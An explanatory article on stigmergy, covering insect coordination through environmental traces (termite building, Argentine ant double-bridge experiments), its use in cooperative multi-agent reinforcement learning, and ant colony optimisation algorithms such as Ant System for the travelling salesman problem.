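# Stigmergy and pheromone-style coordination in cooperative multi-agent learning

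## Coordination through traces, and agents that learn

Stigmergy is coordination through traces. An agent makes a lasting change to its environment, and that change affects what the same agent or another one does later. Ants coordinate this way when they follow a scent trail to food, as do Wikipedia editors when they correct a page that strangers wrote. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites rebuild a damaged nest. Computer scientists later turned the idea into search algorithms, and some now build it into teams of learning agents, which are programs or robots that improve by trial and error. These agents have to cooperate without sending each other messages.

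### What Grassé saw

*A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes two ways biologists explained how insect colonies build before Grassé. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler treated the colony as an organism with its own laws, but conceded that nobody could yet explain how such an organism arose from its members. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud held that each insect works as if it were alone, so collective work is only individual work done in the same place. Insects on a nest do seem to ignore each other, which supports Rabaud's view, but that view made any real cooperation an accident, and termite mounds seem too organized to be accidental.

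*Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes Grassé's observations of termites repairing their nests. At first the termites wander about and drop mud more or less at random. The small heaps then attract more mud and grow into columns, which eventually meet in arches. No termite has to keep track of any other, because the half-built structure prompts the next piece of work. The termites interact through the nest, so an observer who looks only for contact between individuals finds little.

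Grassé coined "stigmergy" from the Greek *stigma*, which he translated as a prick or goad, and *ergon*, work. Holland and Melhuish, in *Introduction to stigmergy*, quote the definition in his English summary: "the stimulation of the workers by the very performances they have achieved". Later writers often translate *stigma* as "mark" or "sign", which shifts the emphasis from stimulating the workers to leaving a record.

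An experiment on a solitary wasp shows that the state of a structure can determine what its builder does next. Females of the genus *Paralastor* build a mud funnel over the nest hole in five stages: a stem, a curve, a bell, a widening of the bell on one side, and the downward edges. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a 1978 experiment in which Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after a wasp had finished the third stage. The wasp inspected the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first. The new hole resembled the one that starts a nest, so it triggered the building sequence from the beginning. Theraulaz and Bonabeau add that if a wasp cannot tell its own work from another wasp's, two wasps can in principle finish one nest together, each continuing from where the other stopped.

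In general terms, stigmergy is a loop. An agent's action leaves a trace in a medium, which is any part of the environment that can hold one, such as soil, a grid of numbers or a shared document. The trace makes some further action more likely, and that action alters the trace, so the next agent responds to a changed trace. According to Holland and Melhuish, agents must at least be able to move around and change their surroundings locally, and the changes must persist long enough to affect later behaviour, which more or less rules out open air and water. They also note that the term has widened since Grassé and now covers scent as well as mud, along with any other environmental change an animal produces.

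### Amounts, shapes, signals and work

Theraulaz and Bonabeau divide stigmergy into two kinds according to what the agents respond to. In quantitative stigmergy the traces are all of one sort, and a stronger trace makes a response more likely. In their example, termites build pillars from soil pellets soaked in a pheromone, a chemical that an animal releases and others of its species respond to. A bigger heap gives off more scent and so attracts more pellets. Pillars can form only above a critical density of builders, because with too few the scent evaporates before the next termite passes. Where they form depends partly on chance, since the process amplifies small random differences between heaps.

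In qualitative stigmergy, different traces trigger different responses. In the *Paralastor* funnel, for example, each finished stage prompts the next kind of building. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's main case is the paper wasp *Polistes*, which adds cells to a flat comb. In real colonies, the measured probability that a wasp builds at a site on the comb's edge was 0.057 where the new cell would share two walls with existing cells, and 0.55 at corners where it would share three. Simulated wasps that built at every such site they met produced ragged, lobed combs, while those that used the measured probabilities produced round combs like natural ones. The example fits the definition a little loosely, because the wasp does the same thing at both sites and only the probability changes, but it is qualitative because the wasp responds to a shape rather than to an amount.

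Parunak (2005), in *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy*, a report for the Canadian defence research agency, distinguishes marker-based stigmergy, in which agents deposit special signals, from what biologists call sematectonic stigmergy, in which agents respond to the state of the work itself. An ant's pheromone trail is a marker. Ant cemeteries are sematectonic because ants pile up their dead by responding only to how densely corpses already lie, and no ant needs to add a signal. Either kind of stigmergy can be quantitative or qualitative. For example, corpse heaps and wasp combs are both sematectonic, but the heap is quantitative and the comb is qualitative.

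A termite pellet is hard to classify as either a marker or part of the work, because it is building material that also carries a scent, and biologists still dispute which of its properties termites respond to. The distinction is clearer for machines. A designer has to add markers, for instance as numbers stored on a map, whereas agents leave traces in the work just by doing the task.

The idea stayed with a small circle of insect specialists until about 1990, by Heylighen's account. One of them, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, also belonged to the Brussels group of the chemist Ilya Prigogine, which studied how order arises spontaneously in physical systems, and there the termites looked like one instance of something general. Since then the concept has travelled a long way. Heylighen, Busseniers and colleagues (2026), in *Stigmergy*, list applications to chemical reactions, social organisation, individual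 cognition, AI, consciousness and the Internet. (Whether a word that covers all of these still picks anything out is a fair question.)

They also tried it on people, asking about 40 anonymous participants to write a story and a discussion paper together. The results were inventive and varied but not very coherent. In *Collective Thinking*, an essay on the same sessions, Heylighen adds that everyone edited one online document at the same time, for an hour, with no leader. The discussion paper was easier to write than the story because it broke into sections that people could work on separately. The exercise had no control group, so it is better evidence about which tasks suit the method than about whether the method works better than a meeting.

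### Learning from reward

Termites' responses are innate, but a learning agent has to find its own. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations. Reinforcement learning adjusts this policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward, a number the designer assigns to good outcomes.

The best-known method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates, *Q(s, a)*, of the total future reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After every step, it corrects one entry by finding the error δ in the old estimate and adding a fraction α of that error to the estimate (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

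$$\delta = \Big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\Big) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and the term with "max" is the value of the best action *b* available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

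Suppose an agent at a fork rates "go left" at 2.0. It goes left, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a place where its best action has an estimate of 5.0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target for this update is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5. The old estimate was 3.5 below the target, so the agent raises it by a tenth of that, to 2.35. It will be somewhat more inclined to go left on its next visit.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random, in case it is better. For a single agent that can see the whole situation, the estimates converge on the correct values, provided it explores enough and lowers its learning rate over time.

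### Several learners, one reward

Cooperative tasks usually break both conditions, since there are several agents and none of them sees everything. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in a state *s*, which no agent sees directly. At each step all the agents act at once, giving a joint action **a** = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. The state then changes to *s′* with probability *T(s, **a**, s′)*, each agent receives its own partial observation, and the team receives a single reward, *R(s, **a**)*. Each agent's policy can use only its own history of observations and actions. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the team's reward.

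Finding the best set of policies is very hard. If two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations in a three-step task, Amato's counting formula gives each agent 7 possible observation histories and therefore 2⁷ = 128 policies, or 16,384 pairs of policies. With five steps, there are more than four billion billion pairs. Practical methods have the agents learn instead of searching all the pairs, which creates two difficulties.

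One is non-stationarity, which means that an agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are also learning. Imagine two robots that must each pick a left or right door at the same moment, without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 1 if they pick the same door and nothing otherwise. Suppose robot A is an independent learner, meaning that it updates its own Q-table and treats robot B as part of the environment. If B goes left four times in five, A's estimate for the left door settles near 0.8. If B then starts going right more often, that estimate is out of date, and B may change again before A has caught up. Independent Q-learning may never converge, though it can work well in practice. Amato writes that what would guarantee convergence is still an open question.

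One fix is for each agent to raise its estimates after good results and ignore bad ones, on the theory that a bad result probably came from a partner's exploration. This works when outcomes are deterministic. When outcomes are partly random, the agent overestimates risky actions, so a milder version also learns from bad results, but more slowly.

Even with perfect estimates, the two robots could still fail to coordinate on a door. Going left is worth 1 if the partner goes left, and going right is worth 1 if the partner goes right, so both robots are correct to rate both doors at 1. If they break the tie at random, they will choose different doors half the time.

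The other difficulty is credit assignment, working out which agent's action earned a shared reward. If nine robots carry a load to the goal while a tenth stands idle, all ten receive the same reward. The Q-learning update doesn't account for which robots did the work, so it raises the tenth robot's estimate of the value of standing idle.

The most common remedy is to train the agents together and have them act separately. In the version described in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which presents a set of team combat tasks in a computer game, the learning algorithm has access to the true state and every agent's history, but each finished policy uses only its own agent's history. One family of methods gives each agent its own Q-function, combines these into a joint value, and trains that value on the team's reward, which gives the algorithm a way to divide credit among the agents.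 In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), Amato knows of no formal definition of centralized training and includes in it any information or coordination that the agents will lack when they act.

Designers could keep the central controller permanently, but it would have to choose among all joint actions, and ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million. Central training also requires a training phase in which all the agents' data can be gathered in one place, usually a simulator. Agents that must learn after deployment have to learn independently.

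### A memory outside the agents

Once the agents are deployed after central training, each acts on its own history, and without a message channel they cannot directly share what they find out. Traces in the environment let them share it without adding anything to the Dec-POMDP model, because a trace is part of the state, laying it is an action, and sensing it is an observation. Krishnan and Mahadevan (2026), in *Stigmergic optimal transport*, describe the environment in such a system as a distributed memory that links individual actions across space and time.

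Traces matter most for simple agents that act only on their current observation. Amato warns that a policy of this kind can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. If the ground carries a record of what happened there, the current observation contains some of that history, including traces of agents that left long ago.

Marks would also help the two robots at the doors. Each robot could leave a mark at the door it chose and prefer the door with more marks, choosing at random when the marks are equal. If the robots choose different doors, each door gains one mark and the tie remains. The first time they choose the same door, that door moves two marks ahead, and both robots go there from then on. A third robot that arrives a week later can read the same marks without having met either of them.

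Traces should fade because the world changes, and a record that only grows would soon mislead. Parunak treats the evaporation of pheromone as an easy way to discard obsolete information, because a trail that no one renews disappears without anyone having to decide that it is out of date. Theraulaz and Bonabeau also use evaporation to explain how an ant colony that finds several food sources comes to exploit the nearest. On a long route the pheromone can evaporate between one forager's trip and the next, while on a short one the traffic renews it.

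The fading rate must be chosen carefully. If traces fade too fast, nothing builds up, as with the scent on a termite heap that has too few builders. Fading also removes only the traces that agents stop renewing. If the reward moved to the other door, the two robots would keep marking the old door at every visit, and its trace would always stay stronger. This is called lock-in, where a group stays with an old choice because its own traces keep reinforcing it.

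## How ants and termites coordinate

### The double bridge

Argentine ants can stay on an old route just as the two robots stay at the old door. The best-known evidence comes from a bridge that splits into two branches between a nest and a food source. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues (1989) let colonies forage across such bridges and counted the ants that took each branch. An Argentine ant lays pheromone on the way out and on the way back, and at a fork it tends to take the branch with more pheromone.

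When the branches were equally long, ants used both at first and then mostly one. In *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants*, von Thienen (2016) reports that more than 80% of the ants ended up on the same branch in 23 of 26 trials. They favoured branch A in ten of these trials and branch B in thirteen, so the colony clearly chose one branch even though the two did not differ. Honeybees, by contrast, work two identical nectar sources equally when both are the same distance from the hive, according to a 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects by Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues. Bees recruit one another by dancing in the hive and lay no trail to the flowers.

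When one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80% of the ants took the short branch in 13 of 14 trials, and in no trial did more than 80% take the long one. The difference in travel time is enough to produce this result without any ant comparing the branches. Suppose one ant leaves the nest at every step, and the branches are 20 and 40 steps long. For the first 20 steps of arrivals, every ant that reaches the food has come by the short branch. When these ants turn back, only the short branch has pheromone at the food end, so most of them return the way they came and mark it again. Ants leaving the nest then find more pheromone on the short branch too.

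The short branch's advantage depends on both branches being there from the start. If the experimenters add the short branch after the colony has settled on the long one, the ants stay on the long one. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that by then the ants have marked the long branch too strongly for the colony to switch.

### A rule for one ant at a fork

Deneubourg and his collaborators described the ant's decision with a choice function, which computer scientists later adapted for search algorithms:

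$$P(A) = \frac{(k+A)^n}{(k+A)^n + (k+B)^n}$$

*P(A)* is the probability that the next ant takes branch A. The *A* and *B* on the right are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, counted most simply as one unit for every ant that has crossed. The constant *k* is the attractiveness of an unmarked branch, so a larger *k* means more ants must pass before their marks make much difference. The exponent *n* sets how sharply ants respond to a difference in pheromone. Goss and colleagues used *k* = 20 and *n* = 2 in their simulations.

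If twenty ants have taken A and none has taken B, the next ant takes A with probability 40² / (40² + 20²) = 1600 / 2000, or 80%. The table gives this case and four others, each with its result for *n* = 1.

| Units on A | Units on B | Next ant takes A (*n* = 2) | Next ant takes A (*n* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52% | 51% |
| 12 | 8 | 57% | 53% |
| 20 | 0 | 80% | 67% |
| 60 | 40 | 64% | 57% |
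| 300 | 0 | 99.6% | 94% |

Branch A has 60% of the traffic in both the 12–8 row and the 60–40 row. With *n* = 2, the next ant after the first 20 has only a 57% chance of taking A, so A's share tends to fall back towards half. After 100 ants the chance is 64%, so A's share tends to grow. Small leads start to grow after about 2*k* / (*n* − 1) ants have crossed, which is 40 here. The first few dozen ants choose almost at random, and the colony then amplifies whatever lead those choices produced. With *n* = 1, a lead tends to shrink however many ants have crossed.

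The same arithmetic shows why a colony can stay on a worse route even though pheromone evaporates. The Argentine ant's pheromone lasts about 30 minutes on average, according to the measurement that Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) cite in *Optimisation in a natural system*. If ten ants a minute cross the long branch, its trace levels off at about 10 × 30 = 300 units. If an experimenter then opens a short branch with no pheromone, each ant has a 0.4% chance of taking it, so one ant tries it about every 26 minutes. More than half of each ant's mark evaporates before the next ant arrives. The pheromone on the long branch evaporates just as fast, but the ants keep renewing it.

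### Single ants respond less sharply

The value *n* = 2 came from fitting the function to the behaviour of whole colonies, and when researchers later measured single ants they found something closer to *n* = 1. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed ants exploring an empty arena. They estimated the pheromone at each point from the number of ants that had already passed over it, and then looked at how ants turned in about 600,000 tracked movements. With *L* and *R* for the pheromone just ahead on the left and on the right, the average turning angle was close to

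$$\alpha = 35^\circ \times \frac{L-R}{L+R}$$

An ant with 60 units of pheromone on its left and 40 on its right turns left by about 7 degrees, and so does an ant with 600 and 400, because the angle depends only on the ratio between the two sides. Psychologists call this pattern Weber's law, which also holds roughly for human judgements of loudness or length.

Perna and colleagues inferred pheromone levels from traffic rather than measuring them. In von Thienen's experiments, the concentrations were known because the experimenters prepared the trails from gland extract or synthetic pheromone. Ants then chose between trails at a fork. For Argentine ants choosing between two marked trails, the fitted exponent was 1.06. Because these two very different methods agree, the proportional response is probably real.

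That leaves a puzzle, because by the table's last column a colony of such ants should drift back to using both branches equally. Perna and colleagues explain the discrepancy by the ant's approach to the fork. An ant does not walk straight. At every step the pheromone biases its direction a little, and random error pushes it about. The bias adds up in proportion to the number of steps *t*, while random errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of *t*. They derive the probability of ending up on the left as

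$$P_L = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{L-R}{L+R}\sqrt{\frac{t}{4D}}\right)\right]$$

where *D* measures the ant's directional error and erf, the error function, is an S-shaped curve that comes from the normal distribution. Take the 60–40 case, where the ratio is 0.2. If the square root equals 1, the ant goes left 61% of the time. If it walks four times as far before the fork, the square root doubles and the figure rises to 71%. So a proportional response at each step can give a more than proportional choice at the end. In a simulated bridge, this produced a lasting preference, with about 70% of the ants on one branch. Real colonies did better than that, though Perna and colleagues had taken the movement values from an open arena, where ants have few edges to follow.

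In von Thienen's simulations, the first few ants have more influence on which branch the colony chooses. The simulations used the measured exponents and a very small *k*, so even a faint early trail drew most of the later ants. With equal branches, more than 80% of the simulated ants chose the same branch in at least 90% of runs, about as often as in the real trials. A colony can therefore settle on one branch without an exponent of 2.

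The simulations did worse on unequal branches. In 93% of real trials, more than 80% of ants used the short branch. The original simulations reached that level in about two thirds of runs, and using the measured exponent lowered the share of runs to 44%. Argentine ants lay more pheromone on the way back from food, and adding this to the simulation raised the share to 57%. Von Thienen then replaced the choice function with a standard curve from research on perception, which includes a small probability that an ant ignores the trail, and the share rose to 72%.

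Ants that ignore the trail give the colony a chance to recover from a bad start. In one set of runs, von Thienen made the first ant take the long branch. When some ants ignored the trail, the short branch still carried more than 80% of the traffic in 51% of runs, but it never did so when every ant detected and followed the trail perfectly.

### When the route changes

Reid and colleagues tested whether Argentine ants can give up an established route. They turned the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, into a metre-long maze with 32,768 possible paths from nest to food. The two shortest paths ran along the outer edges. Sixty colonies, half with 500 workers and half with 1,000, had an hour to forage. The researchers then blocked the bridge that carried most of the traffic and watched for another hour.

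Half of the colonies had explored the maze for at least two hours before food was added, so their exploration pheromone was already on the floor. After the block, 90 to 93% of these colonies found the remaining shortest path, compared with 73 to 79% of the others. These percentages cover only colonies that had a recognisable trail at the time.

Since Argentine ants like to walk along edges, the outer paths might have won for that reason alone. The experimenters therefore ran a second version with 24 colonies, in which they blocked both outer bridges after an hour and opened a new one in the middle. By the end, all seven of the pre-exposed colonies that still had a trail were using a shortest path, as were six of the seven others. (The rest had stopped foraging, probably because they were full.)

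Reid and colleagues conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that Argentine ants can forage well in a changing environment. When the ants in the maze reached the block, they searched nearby for a way round instead of turning back along the strong trail they had just walked. But adapting to a blocked route is easier than switching to a better one. A block forces the ants to look elsewhere and stops them renewing the trail beyond it, whereas a short branch added late leaves the old route open and busy. Together, the maze and late-branch results show that Argentine ants can replace a route that fails but may keep using one that is longer than necessary.

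The exploration pheromone helped partly because single ants moved faster on it, at 10.6 millimetres a second compared with 8.6 on a clean maze. Reid and colleagues also discuss a model, based on work with the big-headed ant *Pheidole megacephala*, that combines a short-lived foraging trail with a longer-lasting exploration trail. The foraging trail fades soon after the food is gone, but the exploration trail keeps ants connected to the rest of the area so they can exploit a new source quickly.

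A trail should last longer when its food source is permanent or grows back. Trails last minutes in some species and days in the leaf-cutting ant *Atta cephalotes*, which harvests permanent sources. *Euprenolepis procera*, one of the species von Thienen tested, eats mushrooms in the Malaysian rainforest. It abandons a trail when a patch runs out and takes up the same trail again when the mushrooms grow back. The ants forage at night, when little light reaches the forest floor, so von Thienen thinks they must be following a pheromone that has lasted since they abandoned the trail.

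### Ants that trust their own memory

An ant can also remember where it has been. *The Effect of Trail Pheromone and Path Confinement on Learning* notes that the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, quickly learns which way to turn at a single fork even without a trail, but has difficulty with a route that alternates right and left. This private information can conflict with the colony's pheromone trail.

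Experimenters train an ant on one branch and then put the trail on the other to test whether it follows its memory or the pheromone. The review *Combining social and private information* reports that inexperienced ants depend strongly on pheromone, which keeps them connected to the nest while they learn. Experienced ants often follow their own memory instead. The balance varies with the species and with how strong or reliable each source of information is. Von Thienen found that memory and motivation both change how an ant responds to a trail, including how faint a trail it reacts to and how often it makes mistakes.

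Memory helps some ants choose the shorter branch of the bridge. Bonabeau and colleagues describe how a *Lasius niger* worker in the middle of the long branch often notices that it is walking almost at right angles to the direction it wants, and makes a U-turn. These turns, together with trail-following, let colonies of this species select the short branch systematically. Argentine ants, the species most often used to demonstrate lock-in, are especially prone to it because they rely mainly on pheromone and less on sight. An engineer who copies only the trail-following therefore risks the same lock-in.

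Ants on a trail also get social information by meeting nestmates. Sakiyama and Wada (2025), in *Naïve ants reach a food source quicker when encountering returning ants*, found that inexperienced *Lasius niger* workers reached food sooner if they met nestmates coming back from it. An ant on a busy trail therefore has at least its own memory, the pheromone and its encounters with other ants to guide it.

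### Repellent marks and crowded trails

Robinson, Jackson and colleagues (2005), in *"No entry" signal in ant foraging*, found that foraging Pharaoh's ants (*Monomorium pharaonis*) lay a repellent pheromone on a branch that leads to no food. Ants that meet it tend to turn back or zigzag. Unlike evaporation, a repellent can turn ants away from a trail that others are still renewing. It may not solve the late-branch problem, though, because the long branch still leads to food and its users have no reason to mark it as unrewarding.

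Traffic can also limit how strong a trail gets. *Lasius niger* workers lay pheromone less often when they meet nestmates on the trail or at the food, according to earlier work cited in *Ant Lasius niger joining one-way trails go against the flow*. In the choice function, every crossing adds the same amount of pheromone, so a popular branch keeps getting stronger. If each ant lays less as the branch gets crowded, the branch gains pheromone more slowly and the ants are less likely to all take the same branch.

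*Lasius niger* ants seem to lay less pheromone on crowded trails because they meet other ants, not because the trail is already strong. Perna and colleagues report that 31% of Argentine ants crossing a narrow bridge towards food were marking after 10 minutes and 26% after 20, which was not a significant change. Earlier experiments on *L. niger* had likewise found no clear sign that ants lay less where the trail is already strong. The standard assumption of a constant deposit may therefore be reasonable for Argentine ants but wrong for a crowded *Lasius* trail.

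Crowding can even stop ants from settling on a single branch. *Optimal traffic organization in ants under crowded conditions* describes an experiment in which *Lasius niger* colonies crossed diamond-shaped bridges of different widths. Most of the traffic on a wide bridge settled on one branch, as the choice function predicts, but on narrow bridges the ants got in one another's way and spread over both.

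### What termites respond to

The classic explanation for how termites coordinate is the scent in their soil pellets, which biologists call a cement pheromone. Bonabeau and colleagues credit the evidence to O. H. Bruinsma's 1979 doctoral thesis on *Macrotermes* termites.

One of Bruinsma's experiments shows that termites build in response to the queen's smell. Workers of *Macrotermes subhyalinus* wall their queen into a chamber. When Bruinsma put a freshly killed queen in various positions, workers built walls at a roughly constant distance from her body, following its outline. A wax dummy had no such effect. The queen gives off a pheromone that gets weaker with distance, and workers drop their pellets where its concentration falls within a certain range. Biologists call this kind of guide a template. It affects where workers build regardless of what they have already built, so the experiment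 is not evidence that pellets attract more pellets.

Models provide another argument for the cement pheromone. Deneubourg showed in 1977 that if pellets release a scent that spreads, evaporates and attracts builders, regularly spaced pillars can form from a random start. Theraulaz and Bonabeau stress that the spacing appears without any termite having a rule for it. But the model shows only that a cement pheromone would be enough to produce the pillars, and another cue that got stronger as a heap grew might produce them too.

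Several experiments since 2017 point to such cues. In *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction by mound-building termites*, Green, Bardunias and colleagues (2017) tracked workers of two *Macrotermes* species in laboratory arenas. Building centred on a few digging sites, and the termites dropped soil in relation to those sites. If a cement pheromone had organised the work, building should have centred on places where soil was piling up. A termite was more likely to join a site when more termites were digging there, and the statistical analysis separated this effect from that of any chemical that might encourage dropping soil.

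Calovi, Bardunias and colleagues (2019), in *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites*, tested whether the shape of the ground affects where termites move soil. They coated curved artificial surfaces with nest soil, left groups of *Macrotermes* workers on them for an hour and measured where soil had moved. Because a strongly curved spot may also be high or steep, they repeated the test with the surfaces in different orientations. Soil movement correlated with curvature, not with height or slope. A heap would therefore attract workers by its shape, which lasts, whereas a volatile scent has to be renewed.

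Moisture may explain how termites detect the curvature. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, studied another species, *Coptotermes gestroi*. The termites picked up pellets wherever they found them, but dropped them mostly where the surface curved strongly and along the boundaries between two kinds of material. Water evaporated faster from all of these places than from their surroundings. A damp bump dries fastest at its tip, and the experimenters showed that evaporation rises in proportion to curvature. A termite that dropped soil where the ground was drying would therefore build on bumps without sensing their shape.

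These results weaken the case for a cement pheromone but don't rule it out. They concern the first stages of building, in small arenas and a few species, so a chemical could still matter at later stages, in other settings or in other species. The idea also has some support from research on ants. Khuong, Gautrais and colleagues (2016), in *Stigmergic construction and topochemical information shape ant nest architecture*, concluded that *Lasius niger* workers add a pheromone to their building material that encourages others to build in the same place.

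If curvature or evaporation turns out to be the main cue, termite building is still stigmergy, but of the kind Parunak calls sematectonic. The growing heap itself would be the trace, with no added marker. The digging result is harder to classify. A hole is a lasting trace, but a termite that joins in because others are digging there at that moment is responding directly to its nestmates, which is not stigmergy.

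## Ant algorithms and digital pheromone maps

An ant colony can settle on the shorter of two branches even though no ant compares them. In 1991 Marco Dorigo and his colleagues published Ant System, an algorithm that uses this effect on problems with too many routes to check one by one. *The Ant System* (Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni, 1996) tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every town on a list once. For 30 towns there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible trips. Ant System was the first of a family of methods now called ant colony optimisation.

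### How Ant System builds a tour

The ants are simulated, usually one per town. Every edge, meaning the direct link between two towns, has a number attached to it called its pheromone, and all the edges start with the same small amount. An ant in town *i* chooses its next town *j* at random from those it has not yet visited, with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\tau_{ij}^{\,a}\;\eta_{ij}^{\,b}}{\sum_{l}\tau_{il}^{\,a}\;\eta_{il}^{\,b}}$$

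where τ is the pheromone on an edge, η is one divided by the edge's length, and the sum runs over all the unvisited towns *l*. The exponents *a* and *b* (α and β in the original) set how much the pheromone and the length count. The pheromone part is close to the choice function for real ants at a fork, with *a* in the place of *n*. The length part is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that helps the ants before any trail has built up.

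On a 30-town test problem, Dorigo and colleagues got their best tours with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. At that setting, a town twice as far away needs 2⁵ = 32 times as much pheromone on its edge to be equally attractive. Distance alone is a poor guide, though, because an ant that always goes to the nearest unvisited town has to finish with whatever long edges are left. Many ants use the good stretches of such tours, but only a few are forced onto any particular bad edge, so pheromone gathers on the good stretches.

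Once every ant has completed its tour, the algorithm measures the tours and updates each edge:

$$\tau_{ij} \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\tau_{ij} + \sum_{k}\frac{Q}{L_k}$$

The sum covers the ants *k* that used the edge, *L* is the length of an ant's whole tour, and *Q* is a constant that had almost no effect in the tests. Here ρ is the share of pheromone lost, but the 1996 paper uses ρ for the share kept, and the two are easy to confuse when implementing the algorithm. After this update, the ants start again on the altered map.

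### Two rounds by hand

In a simple example, two routes connect the same two places, with lengths 1 and 2. Both start with 1 unit of pheromone. Each round, half of the pheromone evaporates, and two ants each deposit 1 divided by the length of their route. The ants ignore length when they choose a route, to isolate the effect of the trail.

| | Pheromone on short route | Pheromone on long route | Chance that an ant takes the short route |
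|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After round 1 | 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 60% |
| After round 2 | 0.75 + 1.2 × 1 = 1.95 | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 68% |

In the first round, one ant takes each route on average. In the second, the short route gets 1.2 of the two ants on average, because each now has a 60% chance of choosing it. The short route gains pheromone first because each ant on it deposits more, and then also because more ants use it. Evaporation speeds this up by removing the equal starting amounts. Without it, the short route's share of the pheromone would be 57% after one round and 62% after two.

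Averages don't show the risk that the ants settle on the long route, though. With two ants, there is a one in four chance that both take the long route in the first round. The long route then has 1.5 units of pheromone and the short route 0.5, so the short route's share falls to 25%. After a few more rounds like that, the ants will hardly ever try the short route. This is the same lock-in as in the double bridge, and using more ants makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

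### What the designers changed

On the bridge, ants come to favor the short branch because those that take it return sooner. Ant System has no such timing difference, since every simulated ant moves one town per step and so finishes a tour of *n* towns after *n* steps, however long the tour is. Ant System instead encodes tour length in the size of the pheromone deposit.

Dorigo and colleagues also tried letting ants mark each edge as they crossed it, as insects do. Over ten trials on the 30-town problem, the best tours averaged 426.7 in length when each crossing added a fixed amount of pheromone, and 427.3 when shorter edges received more. The average was 424.3 when ants waited until the end and deposited pheromone according to the length of the whole tour. That is a gain of less than 1% on one small problem, but there is a good reason to expect it, because a short edge can commit an ant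 to a long one later, and only the length of the whole tour reflects this. The two step-by-step versions worked best when edges kept 99% of their pheromone at each update, while the whole-tour version worked best when they kept only half. Dorigo and colleagues explain that the whole-tour version has to forget some of its early experience to use the better information that arrives later.

Each ant keeps a list of the towns it has visited. The list stops the ant from visiting a town twice, and the algorithm needs it to measure the finished tour and decide which edges get pheromone. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999), in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, count this memory among the features with no counterpart in real ants. That is a little strong, since *Lasius niger* has some memory for routes, though no ant is known to replay a whole journey and evaluate it. They also note that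 some real ants lay more pheromone for richer food, so a deposit that depends on quality has a precedent in nature.

Another change favoured the best ants. One version of Ant System added extra pheromone to the edges of the best tour found so far, as if several more ants had walked it. A moderate number of these extra ants helped the others find good tours sooner, but too many made the search settle early around a suboptimal tour. In *Ant Colony System*, Dorigo and Gambardella (1997) let only the ant with the best tour so far deposit pheromone at the end of a round. This update requires a central comparison of all the tours, which no insect colony could make, although the ants still choose their next town in a decentralised way.

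Dorigo and colleagues also found lock-in, which they call stagnation. When they raised the exponent *a* to 5, the ants ended up repeating the same tour, which was not very good. When *a* was too low, the ants never stagnated but never found very good tours either. The four best settings in their grid all had *a* at 0.5 or 1.

One remedy is to limit the pheromone. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, describe the MAX–MIN Ant System, in which only the best ant deposits pheromone and the level on every edge stays between a fixed floor and ceiling. The two-route example shows why a floor helps. Suppose the ants have used the long route for so long that its pheromone has settled at 1, losing 0.5 and gaining 0.5 each round. Without a floor, the short route's pheromone would halve each round until it was practically zero. With a floor of 0.2, each ant still has a one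 in six chance of trying the short route. The first ant that does so has the best route of that round, so it is the only one to deposit. The short route's pheromone rises to 1.1, the long route's drops to 0.5, and the next ant has a 69% chance of taking the short route.

When experimenters open a short branch late, an Argentine ant colony stays on the long one. An algorithm can escape this trap if it has a pheromone floor, so that some ant tries the new branch, and a score for each path, so that one short trip can outweigh the trail left by all the other ants. Real ants have something like a floor in the constant *k*, but an ant that happens onto the short branch leaves no more pheromone there than it would have left on the long one.

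### How well it works

Dorigo and colleagues tested whether the pheromone trail helped by comparing ants that used it with ants that ignored it on a four-by-four grid of towns. The ants that used it did better, and the search was most efficient with about as many ants as towns.

The comparison with other methods was more mixed. Given an hour each on the same PC, Ant System matched tabu search on the 30-town problem, with average tour lengths of 420.4 and 420.6, and beat simulated annealing, which averaged 459.8. Tabu search and simulated annealing are general-purpose methods, though, and methods built for the travelling salesman problem could find equally good tours in much less time. Ant System also slowed down badly as problems grew. It always found the shortest tour on square grids of up to 64 towns, but the 64-town grid took about 27 hours on an older machine.

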